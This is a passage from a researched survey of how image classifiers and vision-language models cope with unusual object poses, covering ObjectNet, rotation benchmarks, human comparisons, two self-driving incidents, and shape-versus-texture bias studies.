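ObjectNet's controls are looser than a renderer's. A teapot is hard to balance on its spout, so the actual rotations are less evenly distributed than the requested ones and still depend partly on the object. Some contributors held the object in place, so their hands appear in the picture. Every object had to be safe to handle and small enough to move, so the dataset contains no cars or buses.

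### The drop in 2019

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks, published between 2012 and 2018, on the 113 categories that the two collections share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's photographs of the same categories. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, was right 29% of the time.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to rotation. For each category, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms, rotations and viewpoints from best to worst, then averaged the rankings over all categories. ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints, and they concluded that all three matter. But ranking produces a gap even if the setting makes no difference, because the best of several noisy scores is always above the worst. A shared category has about 164 images,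 or 41 per room. If the network were right 29% of the time in every room, the best room would still beat the worst by an average of about

$$2.06\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.15$$

where 2.06 is the average distance between the highest and lowest of four draws from a standard bell curve. That is the whole of the reported gap. The same calculation for the three viewpoints gives about 10 of the 15 points. Real categories varied from under 5% to as much as 80%, which makes the chance gap somewhat smaller, but the ranking is still weak evidence about any single control. The overall drop doesn't depend on it.

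Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet images to test whether the network only needed training on such images. Accuracy on the shared categories rose from 29% to 39% with eight images per category, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64. They contrast this with an earlier survey of other datasets, where eight images per category typically added about 37 points. The comparison is not quite fair, because the survey measured gains over networks trained on one image per category, whereas ResNet-152 had already learned these categories from ImageNet. Still, training on half of ObjectNet did not bring the network near its usual accuracy. One explanation is that its earlier layers, which stayed fixed, didn't carry the information needed to recognise objects in these photographs.

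### Isolating the object

ImageNet photographs mostly show one object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show a whole corner of a room. A classifier that outputs "desk" for a picture of a stapler on a desk gets no credit, although it may have recognised the desk correctly. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, tested how much this matters by drawing a box around the named object in each of the 18,574 images in the categories ObjectNet shares with ImageNet and giving the networks only the contents of the box.

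In Borji's own tests, this raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. The gain over Barbu and colleagues' published figures was only 10 to 15 points, because his networks did worse than theirs on the full photographs. Their code was unavailable at the time, but Borji suspects they averaged each network's answers over several altered copies of an image, which he did not do. Some objects gained far more than the average, such as bananas, for which accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

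In *ObjectNet Dataset*, an earlier version of the analysis, Borji (2020) added a generous 30 points to the best published ObjectNet results and calculated that they would still be at least 15 points below those on ImageNet.

Cropping removes the other objects and enlarges the one that remains, since the program scales every image to the same size before the network processes it. Either change could explain the gain. Cropping leaves an upside-down chair upside down, so unusual poses may still explain some of the remaining gap. So may several problems that Borji found while drawing the boxes. Some images had the wrong label, and others showed odd examples of their category or an object mostly hidden by a hand. A few were so unclear that he doubted whether people could name the object. These problems can't account for most of the errors if Barbu and colleagues' preliminary figure of about 95%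 for human accuracy is roughly right. But their seven annotators said which objects were present in the scene, which is easier than choosing a single label for it.

### Newer models on ObjectNet

The best recent models have closed the gap on the usual measure. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of networks that Meta trained to match images with text, and compared them with others of the same kind. These models can classify images without training on labelled examples (zero-shot classification) by comparing each image with a short text for each category and picking the closest match.

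| Model | Parameters in the vision part | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared categories | ObjectNet, all 313 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder B | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2 B | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| SigLIP 2 L | 0.3 billion | 83.1% | 84.4% | 73.2% |
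| SigLIP 2 g | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| InternVL-C | 5.5 billion | 83.2% | 80.6% | 67.2% |

The small models still do worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while the largest Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 models do slightly better on ObjectNet. These gaps aren't directly comparable with the 40 to 45 point gaps of 2019, because the ImageNet column covers all 1,000 categories while the ObjectNet column covers only the 113 that the two datasets share, and because the 2019 networks had learned their categories from ImageNet.

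Training a linear probe on ImageNet and testing it on ObjectNet gives a comparison closer to the original one. *DINOv3* (2025) quotes such results for ViT-22B, a Google vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. It scored 89.5% on ImageNet and 74.3% on ObjectNet, which still leaves a gap of about 15 points. The paper reports higher ObjectNet scores for SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and its own model, so the gap has probably narrowed further.

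ViT-22B does much better in the zero-shot test. Bolya and colleagues report that, combined with a text model, it scores 87.6% on ObjectNet and 85.9% on ImageNet. The vision network evidently contains the information needed to recognise most ObjectNet images, but a classifier trained on ImageNet uses it less well. The classifier may have learned cues that are reliable only in ImageNet's photographs, though the zero-shot and classifier tests may also differ in other ways, such as how many category names the model can choose from.

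Further training can raise a model's ImageNet score while lowering its ObjectNet score. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) starts from a small version of CLIP that scores 64.4% on ImageNet and 54.7% on ObjectNet. Fine-tuning it on 12 million captioned web images with each of three loss functions raised the ImageNet score to between 65.3% and 66.6% and lowered the ObjectNet score to between 51.0% and 51.6%. The loss function that raised the ImageNet score most also lowered the ObjectNet score most, though the differences between the three were small.

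### What the improvement consists of

A high ObjectNet score doesn't show that a model can handle unusual rotations, because the score averages over photographs that are difficult in several ways. Part of the improvement seems to come from higher-resolution images. EVA 18B, another model in the comparison by Bolya and colleagues, gained 1.4 points on ObjectNet when its input grew from 224 to 336 pixels a side, but only 0.1 on ImageNet. This fits Borji's result, since extra pixels help more with a small object in a cluttered room than with one that already fills the frame. InternVL-C takes 224-pixel images while most other models in the table take larger ones, which may partly explain why it does worse than much smaller models. But ViT-22B reached 87.6% at 224 pixels, so high resolution isn't necessary for a high score.

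Bolya and colleagues also changed their training method one step at a time, keeping the amount of computation and the set of images fixed. Cropping the training images heavily, varying their brightness and colour saturation, and flipping them left to right raised the ObjectNet score by 2.4 points, though none of these changes turns an object over. A later round of training on 22 million videos with machine-written captions added about one point on ObjectNet and 0.2 on ImageNet. Videos often show an object from several sides, which might explain the larger gain on ObjectNet, but Bolya and colleagues did not test this.

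Some models may also have been trained on ObjectNet's test images, which have been on the web since 2019. The licence forbids using the images to adjust a model. Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every image so that others could detect copies in a training set, but this works only if developers check for the border.

More direct evidence suggests that orientation still matters to current models. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered the images in MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, and tested nine open vision-language models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. Flipping the images top to bottom reduced average accuracy more than 39 of the 42 other alterations did at their most severe setting, including heavy noise and fog. They take this as a sign that the models have learned strong expectations about which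 way up a picture should be. The questions probably also account for part of the drop, because a flip makes printed text hard to read and reverses the correct answer to a question about which of two things is higher. The test also turns the whole scene, so it is better evidence about tilted cameras than about overturned objects.

### Objects filmed from all sides

Real photographs aren't necessarily difficult for vision models just because they show many sides of an object. Abbas and Deny found an average drop of 5.2 points on filmed objects, against 29.5 on renders. The filmed objects came from CO3D, a collection of videos that people made by walking in a full circle around ordinary objects. Abbas and Deny removed objects that didn't fit the corresponding ImageNet category and used about 1,000 frames from each of ten categories, including benches, bicycles, toasters and bananas.

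The comparison photographs showed the same categories and came from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that other researchers had collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. Four networks trained on very large collections, including two versions of CLIP, did almost equally well on both sets.

Abbas and Deny suggest that the people filming rarely reached the strangest views, and the geometry supports this. Walking round a bench changes its yaw, but the bench stays on its legs, so the video contains hardly any pitch or roll and no view from underneath. However, the object categories also differ. A banana or a head of broccoli has a very distinctive colour and no strong upright position, while most of the objects in ObjectPose were vehicles and furniture.

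The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. The networks scored 10.4 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, even though nobody had tried to make ImageNetV2's photographs unusual. Collecting a new set of ordinary pictures therefore lowered accuracy twice as much as photographing the object from different sides did. Barbu and colleagues measured ObjectNet's original drop against ImageNet, so some of it would probably have appeared without any rotated objects.

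### The Williston crash

Automated driving is the usual example of why such failures matter. Alcorn and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a Tesla failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. They suggest that the view was unusual and might have been out-of-distribution.

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck with a semitrailer turned left across a highway, and a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, struck the side of the trailer and passed underneath it. The car's driver died. In its 2017 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's systems did not identify the truck crossing the road and were not designed to, so the car neither braked nor warned the driver. The board said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, together with the car driver's inattention, which resulted from relying too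 much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed the car's driver to stop paying attention for long periods.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for vehicle safety, reached a similar view of the technology when it closed its own investigation in January 2017. Automatic braking systems of that generation were meant to prevent rear-end collisions, and the regulator did not expect them to handle a vehicle crossing the car's path.

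These findings describe a design limit. The camera software may also have failed to recognise the trailer, but the car would not have been expected to brake for it in any case. A side view of a truck is close to the canonical view, so it is not unusual in the sense of the rendering experiments. It is unusual only for a camera that looks along a highway, where most trucks appear from behind. The bright sky, which Tesla mentioned in its own account of the crash, would be a problem of contrast rather than pose.

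### Waymo's recall

In February 2024, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reported a more relevant case to the same regulator, in which the object's orientation was part of the cause. In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup truck backwards, with the pickup angled across a traffic lane and the central turning lane. A Waymo car struck the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car struck it too. Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles.

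According to Waymo, the software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck persistently faced different directions. This was a prediction failure, and the explanation implies that the software had detected the pickup and estimated its orientation. The direction a vehicle faces is normally a good cue to where it will go next, but not when another vehicle is towing it, just as an upright outline is not a good cue to "school bus" when the bus has tipped over.

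The collisions are weak evidence of what a network can recognise in a photograph. The diagnosis comes from the company that wrote the software, and Waymo's cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

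## Comparing models with human observers

People's accuracy on the same images is hard to guess in advance, and it shows how many of a model's errors could be due to ambiguity. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), people answered only about 46% of the mental-rotation questions correctly, so the best model's 40% on the quarter-turn questions was not far from human performance. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), nine people judged whether one written character was a rotated copy of another. They got every pair right, typically in two to three seconds, even in less familiar scripts such as Armenian and Malayalam, so ambiguity can't explain a model's errors on those pairs.

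### Naming objects in unusual poses

Abbas and Deny had tested only networks on their rotated objects. They then joined Ollikka and others to give people and models the same test, in a study released in 2024 and published in 2025.

The group took 3D models of 51 kinds of object, each with a clear upright position, and rendered every object without a background in 180 random orientations. They gave these pictures to EfficientNet, the Noisy Student network that had done best in Abbas and Deny's study. For each object they kept the upright view, one rotated view that EfficientNet named correctly and one that it got wrong. EfficientNet made no errors on six objects, so the final set had 147 images instead of 153.

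Each question offered two names for the object, so guessing would score 50%. The wrong name was the incorrect answer EfficientNet had given or, if it had been right, usually its second-ranked answer. The observers were 24 students in Finland. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern of coloured squares then covered the screen for half a second to interrupt further processing. The students later answered the same questions with no time limit, taking two seconds on average.

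| Viewer | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
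| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With enough time, people were just as accurate when the object was in an unusual pose, so almost all of these images contain enough information to choose the right name. The accuracy of the five vision networks fell by more than 30 percentage points. The artificial look of the renderings can't be the main reason for this drop, because the same networks were right 91% to 100% of the time on objects within 10 degrees of upright.

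The networks' 67.1% exaggerates how badly they would do on random poses. It gives equal weight to the poses that EfficientNet had named correctly, on which the five networks scored 80.0%, and to those it had got wrong, on which they scored 54.2%. In Abbas and Deny's study, EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of poses. If random poses contained the two kinds in that proportion, the networks would score about

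$$0.855 \times 80.0\% + 0.145 \times 54.2\% \approx 76\%$$

This would still be far below the human score. Ollikka and colleagues make the same point with the easier poses alone. People were nearly perfect on these, while SWAG, the best of the five networks, was right 82% of the time.

Gemini 1.5 Flash's score corresponds to about two errors. The group points out that the 3D models were available online, so the Gemini models may have done well because they had trained on pictures of the same objects. Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%, possibly in part because an answer that was neither of the two names counted as wrong. On the poses that EfficientNet had got wrong, a different wording of the question lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%.

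### Accuracy after a brief glimpse

Two-choice scores are easier to interpret after a correction for guessing. If a viewer recognises a share $k$ of the objects and guesses on the rest, the expected accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1$$

By this measure, people who saw the image for 40 milliseconds recognised about 80% of the upright objects but only 40% of those in unusual poses. At 150 milliseconds, they recognised 96% and 77%. The longer look helped with both, but much more with unusual poses.

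Ollikka and colleagues conclude that brief exposure reduces people to the level of deep networks, but the match between 69.8% and 67.1% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They used pilot experiments to choose the two exposure times so that accuracy would fall between chance and perfect. Human accuracy rises from near chance to near perfect as exposure gets longer, so it must match a network's score at some exposure time.

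The unlimited-viewing test also differed from the brief-viewing tests in ways other than time. People had already glimpsed the images once, they could read the two names while looking at the object, and no pattern covered the image afterwards. The researchers expected the earlier glimpse to matter little because the unlimited test was so easy. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds better isolates the effect of viewing time because the procedure was otherwise the same.

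### Which images people and networks get wrong

Two viewers with the same accuracy can fail on different images. To measure this, Ollikka and colleagues calculated error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa. If viewers $i$ and $j$ are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ and their errors are unrelated, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should be

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

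Error consistency compares this with the share actually observed:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, two viewers who are each right 70% of the time should agree in this sense on 58% of images by chance. If they agree on 79%, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

The five networks were significantly more consistent with one another than with people who had seen the images for 40 milliseconds. The poses that EfficientNet had failed on were also much harder for the other networks, but not significantly harder for people. So the people did not simply behave like networks, even though their accuracy was similar.

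Two features of the design probably widened this difference. Half of the rotated images were chosen because a network had failed on them and half because it had succeeded, which makes other networks more likely to agree about them. And if people recognised only 40% of the objects and guessed on the others, much of their pattern of errors was random. Random errors match other observers' errors only by chance, so low consistency with the networks doesn't by itself show that people use different cues.

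Ollikka and colleagues think that even hurried people rely on an object's overall structure, while networks rely on its details. Some individual errors fit this view. The networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people chose correctly. People often mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar outline and colour, while the networks got it right, perhaps from the pattern on the jellyfish's body. Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge that testing their explanation would require changing an object's texture separately from its structure.

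### Why people might need more time

The experiment is good evidence that people need to see an object for longer if its pose is unusual. It doesn't show what the brain does with the extra time.

The brain may simply gather more evidence during a longer exposure, since any glimpse is noisy and different kinds of detail reach the visual areas at different times. Feedback within the visual system may also explain the improvement. Ollikka and colleagues cite studies in which signals travel mostly in one direction for about the first 80 milliseconds, after which later areas begin to influence earlier ones. They also cite evidence that a masking pattern disrupts this feedback. The brain may also use areas outside the visual system, for instance to direct the eyes to different parts of the object, but exchanges with those areas seem to start only after about 150 milliseconds, too late to explain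 the improvement between the two exposure times. A short exposure both reduces the evidence and interrupts the feedback, so this experiment can't separate the first two explanations.

The five vision networks have no such feedback and use the same amount of processing for every image. The researchers suggest that adding feedback could make networks more robust. This is plausible, but in their own results Gemini 1.5 matched people without visibly taking longer, since it answered in one or two words.

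People's experience of seeing objects from many sides could be just as important. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), people and models had to find the one picture in a set that showed a different object. This task requires matching shapes rather than naming them. VGGT, a network that learns from several views of a scene, scored 83.0% on a normalised scale, which was not significantly different from people's 78.9%. DINOv2-Large, the network that supplies VGGT's image features, scored 28.5%. The gap between the two networks isn't due to training alone, because VGGT can compare the pictures directly while DINOv2 processes each one separately.

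Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge as their main limitation that they did not measure how human accuracy changes with the angle of rotation. This is hard to measure with familiar objects, because once people have recognised a violin in one pose they recognise it easily in others, so each person can see each object in only one pose. The same rotation also affects different objects differently. Many of the images that people failed to recognise when hurried showed a long object, such as a corkscrew, pointing towards the viewer, or hid an identifying part, such as the face of a watch. But a parachute was difficult after only an in-plane rotation. Without measurements across angles, it is unknown whether people in a hurry also do worst at about 90 degrees, as networks do.

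### What newer tests measure

As of October 2026, no published test appears to measure how well the most capable current models name objects in unusual poses. The nearest equivalent is Saxena and colleagues' test with flipped images, but it covered only open-weight models (those that anyone can download) and used questions about whole scenes. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemma 3 recognised an elderly person in an upright portrait but labelled the rotated version an animal. A single case can't show how common such errors are, so we can't tell whether Gemini 1.5's success has become normal.

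Most newer tests measure whether a model can identify the rotation itself, which is a different ability from recognising a rotated object. A person can name an upside-down chair without working out how far it has turned, and a model might detect that a picture is upside down from the sky alone, without recognising anything else in it. Imagining how an object would look after a rotation is a third ability, because the answer isn't visible in the image. A model's score on one of these abilities is poor evidence about the others.

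### Reporting how far a picture has turned

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees anticlockwise and asked models to choose the angle. They cropped every photograph to a square so that its proportions wouldn't reveal the answer. They also removed pictures that look much the same whichever way up they are, such as a tabletop photographed from directly above.

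The table gives results for the smaller of the study's two sets, which contains 50 photographs that an annotator marked as less obvious. The human figures come from three computer science students, one of whom was an author. Guessing would score 25%.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
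| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 50% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 63% | 85% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

The models' high scores on upright pictures are weak evidence that they can detect uprightness, because a model that always answered "0 degrees" would get all of those pictures right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, labelled 95% of upright pictures correctly but only 3% of upside-down ones. The larger models from OpenAI and Google do recognise most upside-down pictures.

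None of the models is reliable on sideways pictures. When Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o only whether a picture had been turned clockwise or anticlockwise, it answered "anticlockwise" for 248 of the 300 anticlockwise pictures and 259 of the 300 clockwise ones, so its answers did not distinguish the two directions. GPT-5 did considerably better on this question, but not on the question with four choices, where it often confused sideways pictures with upright or upside-down ones.

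Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering mostly didn't help, even though people may need extra processing for unusual views. It improved accuracy at some angles and worsened it at others. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 63% to 88% at 90 degrees but fell from 19% to 3% at 270 degrees. Written reasoning is a poor substitute for feedback in the visual system, though, so we can infer little about human vision from this result.

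A simple procedure worked better. The program rotates the picture by each of the four angles, asks the model about all four versions, subtracts the added rotation from each answer and takes a majority vote. Suppose a model recognises upright and upside-down pictures but answers "90 degrees" for every sideways one. It will be right about the two versions that are upright or upside down and about one of the two sideways versions, so three of the four votes will be correct. GPT-4o scored between 80% and 88% at every angle with this procedure. However, the procedure needs four times as many queries and works only if the picture has turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.

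Training on the task helped only partly. When Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs, its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, but its accuracies at 90 and 270 degrees kept swinging, one rising as the other fell. They suggest that either the model's image encoder doesn't supply enough information about direction or the rest of the model doesn't use it. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026) supports the second explanation, because a simple regression on the output of such encoders recovered orientation to within 3 degrees on average.

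### Reporting how far an object has turned

RotBench rotates the whole picture in its own plane. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead used photographs of 73 products on a turntable, which show different sides of each product as it turns. They tested 12 vision-language models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (March 2026) did best overall. Five people answered a sample of the same questions.

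| Question about two photographs | Guessing | Nine open models (average) | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50.0% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Was the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3% | 39.2% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Was it less than, equal to or more than 90°? | 33.3% | 37.1% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Which of nine angles was it? | 11.1% | 19.6% | 34.6% | 56.5% |

The models could have achieved their high scores on the first question without understanding rotation. When the object had not turned, the two photographs were the same file, so a model only had to detect whether they differed.

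The scores for exact angles fit this reading. The nine possible angles were equally common, so a model that recognised identical photographs and answered "90 degrees" to everything else would be right 2/9 of the time, or 22.2%. Four of the 12 models scored exactly that. Three open models that the researchers examined closely answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees between 92% and nearly 100% of the time, although those angles were correct only a third of the time. GPT-5.4 gave one of these answers 69% of the time. The open models still favoured these angles when the photographs were removed, so the preference comes at least partly from language rather than from the images. People also found exact angles difficult, but when they were wrong they typically chose a neighbouring angle, such as 45 degrees instead of 30.

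The models could give only very short answers, which may have lowered the scores of those that normally reason at length. In a separate test with three small open models, written reasoning raised the average score over all tasks by less than a point for two of them and lowered it for the third. Giving a model a rough text estimate of the angle, extracted from its internal activations, helped much more. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on small, medium and large turns from 40.7% to 66.7%.

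*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026), which also tests orientation, reports poor results for most of the open models it covers, particularly on questions that require a precise answer.

### Imagining a rotation

Wang, Cai and colleagues also showed a photograph of an object and asked which of four other photographs showed it after a stated rotation, such as 150 degrees clockwise. All four showed the same object, so recognising it did not help. People chose correctly 87.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

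Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested whether models can read a rotated image separately from whether they can predict it. They made 342 pictures of short character strings that remain readable upside down. For example, "16" becomes "91", because the 6 turns into a 9 and the order reverses. Nine open-weight models had to read the original picture, read the rotated one, and predict what the rotated one would show from the original alone.

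Qwen3.5-VL-9B read 96.2% of both the original and the rotated pictures but predicted only 2.3% of the rotated strings. The best predictor, MiniCPM-V-4.5, predicted 6.1%. The rotated pictures were easy to read because the researchers excluded characters with no rotated reading, so each picture looks like an ordinary upright string. Reading them therefore didn't require the models to cope with rotation.

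Models that received the strings as typed text also had much more trouble predicting the rotated form than repeating what they had been given, so the failure isn't purely visual. Part of the difficulty is knowing what each character turns into and reversing the order, which a person might do by rule without imagining anything. The study's 68 pairs of drawings and icons that change meaning when inverted come closer to testing whether a model can imagine a view. The models named 41% to 59% of the rotated pictures when they could see them and predicted 9% to 26% when they couldn't. The study appears to have no human baseline, so we can't tell how many of these pairs people would find difficult.

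People do find it hard to imagine a scene's layout from some new viewpoints, as *4MT-VLM* (2026) shows. Human accuracy fell from 100% when the viewpoint stayed the same to 75% when it moved halfway round, while the models' combined accuracy fell from 61% to 23%. The human figures seem to come from a single set of 100 answers, 20 for each viewpoint, so they are rough. In 10 of their 14 errors, people chose the wrong option closest to the correct layout, whereas the models' errors were spread almost evenly across the wrong options.

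## Setting shape against texture

The cue-conflict test is one way to check Ollikka and colleagues' suggestion that networks rely more on an object's details than on its overall structure. Each image combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, and the category the viewer names indicates which cue the viewer relied on. The distinction matters for unusual views because turning an object changes its outline but often leaves its surface pattern recognisable.

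### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made such images with neural style transfer. (CNNs are convolutional networks.) This method runs two pictures through a trained network, then adjusts a third picture until it matches the first in content and the second in style. Content is the pattern of the network's responses across the picture. Style is a table of how strongly pairs of features occur together,

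$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x} F_i(x)\,F_j(x)$$

where $F_i(x)$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $x$. Because the sum covers every position, the table contains no information about where anything is. A picture that matches the style of elephant skin therefore has elephant-like wrinkles all over it, including in the background.

The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. The textures came from 48 pictures, three per category. For animals these were mostly patches of skin or fur, and for manufactured objects they were often many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, and combined them into 1,280 images. If a viewer names the shape category in $n_s$ images and the texture category in $n_t$, then

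$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Answers that match neither category don't count, and nor do the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same category.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, which date from 2012 to 2015, scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Newer models score higher. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) found a shape bias of 53% to 74% in vision-language models that answered multiple-choice questions about the same images. They could move shape bias as low as 49% or as high as 72% by changing only the wording of the question.

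### Where the preference for texture comes from

One explanation for the preference for texture is that ImageNet doesn't require anything else. Geirhos and colleagues tested a BagNet, a network that sees only patches nine pixels wide, with no information about how they fit together. The correct category was among its top five predictions for 70% of ImageNet photographs. They then gave every training photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for identifying the object. The BagNet scored only 10% on such images, but a ResNet-50 trained on them scored 79% and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, which shows that the same network can learn to prefer either texture or shape.

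In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) got a similar effect without using paintings. Standard training crops each photograph at random, sometimes to less than a tenth of its area. They reasoned that this often removes the object's overall shape but leaves its texture, so they used larger crops. They also distorted the colours, blurred the images and added noise. The table shows the results for ResNet-50. Each row adds one change to those above it, except for rotation, which they tested alone.

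| Training images | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Rotated by 90°, 180° or 270° | 19.4% | 10.8% | 45.1% | 75.7% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Larger crops | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger changes, longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

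Hermann and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the network's design. This is true when their changes to the training images are combined, but no single change raised shape bias by more than 13 points. The four designs they compared differed by up to 17 points with standard crops, from 11.2% to 28.2%. In the 2019 version of *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias*, three networks modelled on the primate visual system ranged from 14.9% to 36.7%, and replacing convolution with attention, the operation that transformers use, made little difference (20.2% against 23.2%). None of these designs reached 50% without a change in the training images.

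### Equal ratios from unequal abilities

Suppose one model names the shape in 10 of 200 images and the texture in another 10, while a second model names the shape in 80 and the texture in 80. Both have a shape bias of 0.5, although the first recognised the shape or texture in only 20 images and the second did so in 160. A model's shape bias can also rise without the model getting any better at recognising shapes, if it names the texture less often.

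In one of Hermann and colleagues' comparisons, a network's shape bias was higher almost entirely because it recognised textures less often. They trained a ResNet-50 to report how far a picture had been rotated, then trained only its final layers to name objects. Its shape bias was 32.3%, ten points higher than an ordinary ResNet-50's. Its answers matched the shape in 14.2% of images and the texture in 29.8%, compared with 13.5% and 48.2% for the ordinary network.

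The list of permitted answers also affects the score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model whose best guess is "rabbit" gets credit for "cat" if rabbits aren't on the list. On average, convolutional networks that could answer with any ImageNet category named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. With a restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape bias calculated from these averages would be 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one.

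Kim and colleagues also had people name the shapes and textures in the images. Agreement between people, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People's shape bias of 96% may therefore be partly due to textures they could not recognise.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three further objections to the cue-conflict experiment. The textures contain colour and pieces of shape. For example, a texture made of bottles still has bottle outlines. The texture also covers the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the image than the object does. Finally, people answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which could have steered them towards shape.

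The networks didn't use the icons, so the icons can't explain their answers. The background is a more serious problem. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 models on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from the background. This raised shape bias substantially, about as much as training on stylised images does.

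Burgert and colleagues instead took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the squares. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and to remove colour, they converted the image to grey. They counted a 3 × 3 grid as a test of global shape and a 6 × 6 grid as a test of local shape. The 20 human participants chose from written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

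| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

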